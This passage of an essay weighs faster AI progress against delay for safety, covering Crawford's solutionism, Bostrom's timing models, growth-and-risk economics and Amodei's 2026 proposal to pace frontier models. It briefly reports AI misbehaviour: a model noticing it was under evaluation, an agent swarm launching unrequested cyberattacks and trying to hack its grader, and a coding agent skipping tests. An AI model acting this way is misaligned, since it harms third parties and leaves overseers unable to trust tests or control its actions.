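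In a digest of links less than two weeks earlier, Crawford had discussed Anthropic research suggesting that failures of powerful AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That would suit his approach, which draws on industrial safety. He agreed that people had underrated accidents, but doubted that the finding would hold as AI improves, because a more coherent system is also better at pursuing a wrong goal. He was no less worried than before about the classic scenario of misaligned AI.

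### When nobody is left to learn

Factory owners could learn from accidents, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* partly concedes this objection. It describes learning from disasters as a reliable way to improve safety, but one that requires people to die first. Crawford also accepts that as technology becomes more powerful, people need to anticipate more of its dangers.

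Crawford replies that people have already begun to do so. Genetic engineers voluntarily paused certain experiments for about eight months while organising their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, so as to agree on safety procedures first. Early carmakers did very little safety testing, whereas developers of self-driving cars do a great deal, much of it in simulation. AI researchers were discussing the dangers of very advanced systems long before anyone could build one.

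Crawford admits that foresight has limits. Nobody guessed that X-rays were harmful, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. Alexander Fleming did predict that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed the drugs anyway.

Most of Crawford's examples still rely on trial and error, but with smaller errors. A drug company gives a new medicine to a few volunteers before selling it to millions. In January 2026, one of Waymo's driverless cars hit a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles an hour. Crawford reckoned that this would do more than five times the damage, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. He wanted to wait for the full investigation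 before judging fault. Waymo's engineers can use the findings to improve the cars.

For AI, this approach works only if small failures give warning of large ones. They may not if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem Underwriters Laboratories didn't have when testing electrical wire. Crawford's February 2026 digest covered Apollo Research's attempt to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it didn't think it could learn much from the results without substantial further experiments. The digest also reprinted a warning from Chris Painter of METR that models now do so well on question-and-answer tests of dangerous abilities that the tests can barely rule anything out.

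A solutionist can treat misleading tests as another problem to work on, and researchers are doing so. But Crawford's confidence that effort will succeed is based on a history in which people could fail and try again. That history gives much less reason to expect success on the first attempt.

### What each side conceded

In his 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford asked how much loss a slight cut in existential risk would justify. One commenter quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. Crawford pointed out that, by the same logic, cutting it by a thousandth of a point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. One reply accepted that trade in the abstract but doubted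 that anyone could recognise so small a reduction in practice. Another commenter said he wouldn't accept the 10-million-year delay.

Crawford then suggested that the disagreement might stem from his leaning towards a person-affecting view. This view judges an action by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives little or no weight to creating additional people. He said he might feel differently about speed if people were already immortal.

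About 8 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology would prevent all of those deaths, removing that percentage point of risk would justify delaying it by about 16 months. The same reduction in risk would justify a longer delay for a less powerful technology, but even for one that would prevent only 1 percent of deaths, the delay would be about 130 years, far less than 10 million years.

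The two sides were much closer on practical matters, and their argument in 2021 was mostly about priorities. Crawford supported investment in AI safety, better biosafety in laboratories and occasional short moratoriums. Most of the commenters denied wanting to stop progress in general. They thought it was good but less urgent than reducing existential risk, since the world already spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development and almost nobody works on existential risk. One wrote that people worried about AI generally considered alignment research a much better use of money than trying to slow the technology, which other countries might develop anyway.

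By 2024 Crawford was complaining that talk of steering technology was turning into calls to slow or halt AI. He still conceded to Collier that societies can and should steer which technologies they create, and that reducing the risk of rare disasters is worthwhile even when it solves no everyday problem. Collier conceded that America's overregulation of nuclear power was a terrible mistake, and said she could easily imagine people worried about AI making a similar one. She also granted that focusing on worst cases can distort thinking.

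They still disagreed about regulators. Collier thought a competent agency could be good for an industry, as in aviation. Crawford has also praised America's aviation regulator for how it learns from safety incidents, by encouraging anonymous reports and going easier on violators who report themselves. But he still rejects advance approval for AI.

### Crawford's position since 2025

Crawford developed his wider philosophy in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he released online in instalments and which MIT Press is due to publish. The Foresight Institute's summary of an interview about the book describes solutionism as a kind of optimism that acknowledges risks. In the manifesto, Crawford predicts that humans will move into management as AI takes over more work. He has since added that they will eventually move into governance.

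Managers need reliable subordinates, and in *As we may vibe* Crawford describes training his AI coding agents. He offered to write a specification for his first app, but Claude Code replied that this was too much process. He let it go ahead, and the app became buggy. He then found that the agent hadn't been writing automated tests, so he gave his agents instructions on standard engineering practice. This followed the old pattern of fixing things after they go wrong, which worked because a buggy app does little harm.

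At Harvard in November 2025, Crawford debated Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is mainly concerned with corporate power. The Berkman Klein Center, which hosted the event, described the wider debate over AI as one between accelerationists, "safetyists" and sceptics. By elimination, Crawford was the accelerationist, but the label fits him poorly. According to The Conf's report, *AI Triad*, he suggested that an "intelligence age" might sustain economic growth of 20 percent a year, and he thought AI could do great good if people managed it well.

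An economy growing 20 percent a year doubles in less than four years, whereas at Cowen's 2.5 percent it would take 28. The faster AI changes the world, the less time people have to learn from mistakes. After Eastman published her findings in 1910, reformers needed several years to get compensation laws passed in most states. In five years of 20 percent growth, an economy would reach about two and a half times its starting size.

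McGrail agreed with much of what Crawford said about AI's potential, but argued that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe calls for precautions, just as it would for a passenger deciding whether to fly. His proposals for transparency, outside audits and testing before release are close to Crawford's. He went further by suggesting that government might need to slow development.

Crawford has been quieter about slowing AI in 2026. No post on the Roots of Progress newsletter from April to early September has a title about it, although the "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out in that period. His earlier principles would allow a temporary pause with a definite purpose, like the one before Asilomar. But that pause was voluntary and involved a small group of scientists. To enforce a pause on competing AI companies, a government would probably have to know who is training large models, which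 comes close to the licensing and tracking he opposes.

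## The case for steering before speeding up

Crawford accepts a short pause if it has a definite purpose. Many people in the AI existential-risk community would accept a far longer one, because they think delay does very little harm compared with extinction. Nick Bostrom, whose 10-million-year figure came up in Crawford's 2021 discussion, worked out this argument long before anyone had built a capable AI system.

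### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for speed. An advanced civilisation could settle other star systems, and their energy goes to waste until it does. By Bostrom's most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

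Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore remove only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would remove entirely. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who care about total well-being should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

A little algebra shows how much delay this allows. Suppose that the future lasts T years and that building AI now carries an extinction risk of p. Waiting d years would lower the risk to q. Going ahead now gives (1 − p)T expected years, and waiting gives (1 − q)(T − d). Waiting is better when

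d/T < (p − q)/(1 − q).

If the delay cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 percent. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of up to about 11 million years is worthwhile. If we count only the 40 or so years that people now alive have left, the limit is about five months.

This formula understates the case for waiting because it gives no value to the years of delay, which people would still live through. If a year before advanced AI is half as good as a year after it, the five-month limit rises to nearly a year.

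Assuming that humanity lasts a billion years is much more generous, because it requires humanity to become very safe once it has got past AI. If a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction remained permanently, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 more years, and the same one-point cut would justify a delay of about 11 years. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk by itself, so the whole argument also depends on people using the time to reduce it.

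### Counting only present lives

Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that his conclusion was weaker on the person-affecting view, towards which Crawford leans. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, and he put this disaster in the same broad range as poverty and disease. Speed would matter more if new technology could greatly extend people's lives, because some people alive now would die before it arrived.

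Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up this case in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching with an extinction risk of x then gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 percent.

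These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but most people who favour delay want to launch later. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for someone who cares equally about all future years of life:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
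|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each year's reduction is proportional to the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent, safety work that removes a tenth of it each year lowers it by about two percentage points in the first year. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year. Four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so a year of waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about two points. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk falls, so a long delay isn't worthwhile.

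But one in 40 is far above the present death rate, which is about 0.8 percent a year by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan but shifts many deaths that would occur in old age to the next few years. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, some delay is worthwhile in his model only when the initial risk is above about 19 percent. At today's death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 percent. Short delays therefore do considerably less harm than the table implies.

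Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one later. A pause could also push work into military programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, and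 he leaves future generations out of the paper, though including them would strengthen the case for delay.

### Can faster growth be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the critics who answered Cowen's essay, question whether slowing down reduces risk at all. They point out that dangerous technologies already exist and would remain dangerous if progress stopped. Even a small yearly risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually.

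Humanity can therefore survive for long only by reaching a safer stage, and the risk it faces on the way depends on how long that takes. If the dangerous stage carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 18 percent over 40 years but just under 10 percent over 20. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies this reasoning to AI in *AI acceleration*. If safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of twenty exposes people to the risk for less time.

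This works only if the later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can make them safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more worth protecting, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk rises while a society has dangerous technologies but is too poor to spend much on controlling them, then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution.

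The curve falls fast enough only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the speed of this drop with γ, as in the earlier interest-rate formula. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if γ is above 1. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even if policymakers make the best choices by their own standards.

In one simulation, an assumed present risk of about 0.1 percent a year gives humanity a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An added extinction risk of little more than 1 percent from building AI too hastily would cancel the gain.

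The simulation models the danger of having a technology, but much of the worry about AI is about creating it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the danger of creation. If each new system carries a fixed chance of disaster, building systems faster brings a disaster forward without making it more likely. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes the same point using Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means destruction.

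If haste makes each step more dangerous, speed increases the total risk. Suppose doubling the pace makes each year four times as risky. The work takes half as long, so the total risk roughly doubles. This probably applies to AI, because researchers need time to understand one system before they use it to build a more capable one.

The favourable result also requires technologies to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace. If the dangerous technology advances slowly enough, humanity may survive, but if it outruns the safety measures, catastrophe becomes certain. The same commenter raises a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, general growth would favour unsafe AI.

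The planner in the model balances consumption against survival, but an AI company competing for customers would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, and they say the result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. Another difficulty is that dangerous AI could arrive before societies are rich enough to spend much more on safety.

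In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth faster than that would add risk. Their work gives the AI existential-risk community a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI companies are moving too slowly.

### Building protections first

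Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. For example, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Changing the order in which inventions arrive can reduce risk even if overall progress doesn't slow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

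Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of this argument called d/acc in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He worried that governments would use technological dangers to justify surveillance and central control, so he favoured protections that don't require people to trust a powerful authority, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. This approach suits progress studies well because it relies mostly on inventing things.

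By January 2025, Buterin thought that better defences might not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. He suggested giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. That would need the kind of powerful control over hardware that d/acc was supposed to avoid, although he proposed dividing it among several international bodies.

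People can also misjudge which technologies protect them. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because older ones were poisonous or flammable, and decades later scientists found that the new chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Crawford's argument for broad progress draws on this sort of uncertainty. But some technologies are much easier to judge. Better ventilation, for example, helps against many airborne germs and is of very little use to an attacker.

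AI safety is one of the harder cases. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote with Patrick Collison in 2018 about declining returns to science, argued in his 2023 notes on artificial superintelligence that practical alignment work speeds up AI. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it also made chatbots useful enough to attract huge numbers of customers and large investments.

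In a 2025 essay, Nielsen questioned whether alignment should be the main goal. A superintelligent system that obeyed its users perfectly could still help some of them discover and build terrible weapons, so alignment would have to come with protections against misuse.

Crawford also links safety knowledge to building a technology, but he sees this as a reason against a general slowdown, while Nielsen worries that safety researchers are hastening the danger. One way to choose between projects is to ask whether companies would pay for them anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to make a model helpful and polite but less reason to pay for tests that might delay a release, so outside money and regulation can add more to testing.

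### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, two months after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he shares much of the progress movement's optimism. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

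Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, misaligned to a similar degree, could take over the entire internet.

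Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom, he thinks time becomes more valuable once researchers have the right systems to study.

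His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, similar to what some bank supervisors have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones.

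Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting the industry set its own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown might protect its lead. He reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably, but he saw no reason to entrust them or Amodei with so much power. His objection supports public control of pacing but does not address the technical case for more time.

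In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into principles for legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Cowen had dismissed international cooperation in 2023, and a hotline is some evidence against him, though it is much easier to agree to share warnings than to limit training.

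Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work such as alignment. This reassignment is an example of differential technology development within one company. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

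*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to give up several weeks of it, which partly answers Karpf's suspicion. But Anthropic's competitors don't have to pause, so the delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks.

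Even a small reduction in risk would justify so short a delay. Assume a 10 percent extinction risk and count only the 40 remaining years of present lives. By the earlier formula, postponing advanced AI by one week is then justified if it reduces that risk by about 0.04 percentage points, and postponing it by the full six weeks is justified if it reduces the risk by about a quarter of a point. Anthropic's extra work could plausibly meet the lower requirement, particularly if other companies copied it. The year or two that Amodei wants would have to reduce the risk by several points, and no single company can delay advanced AI that long.
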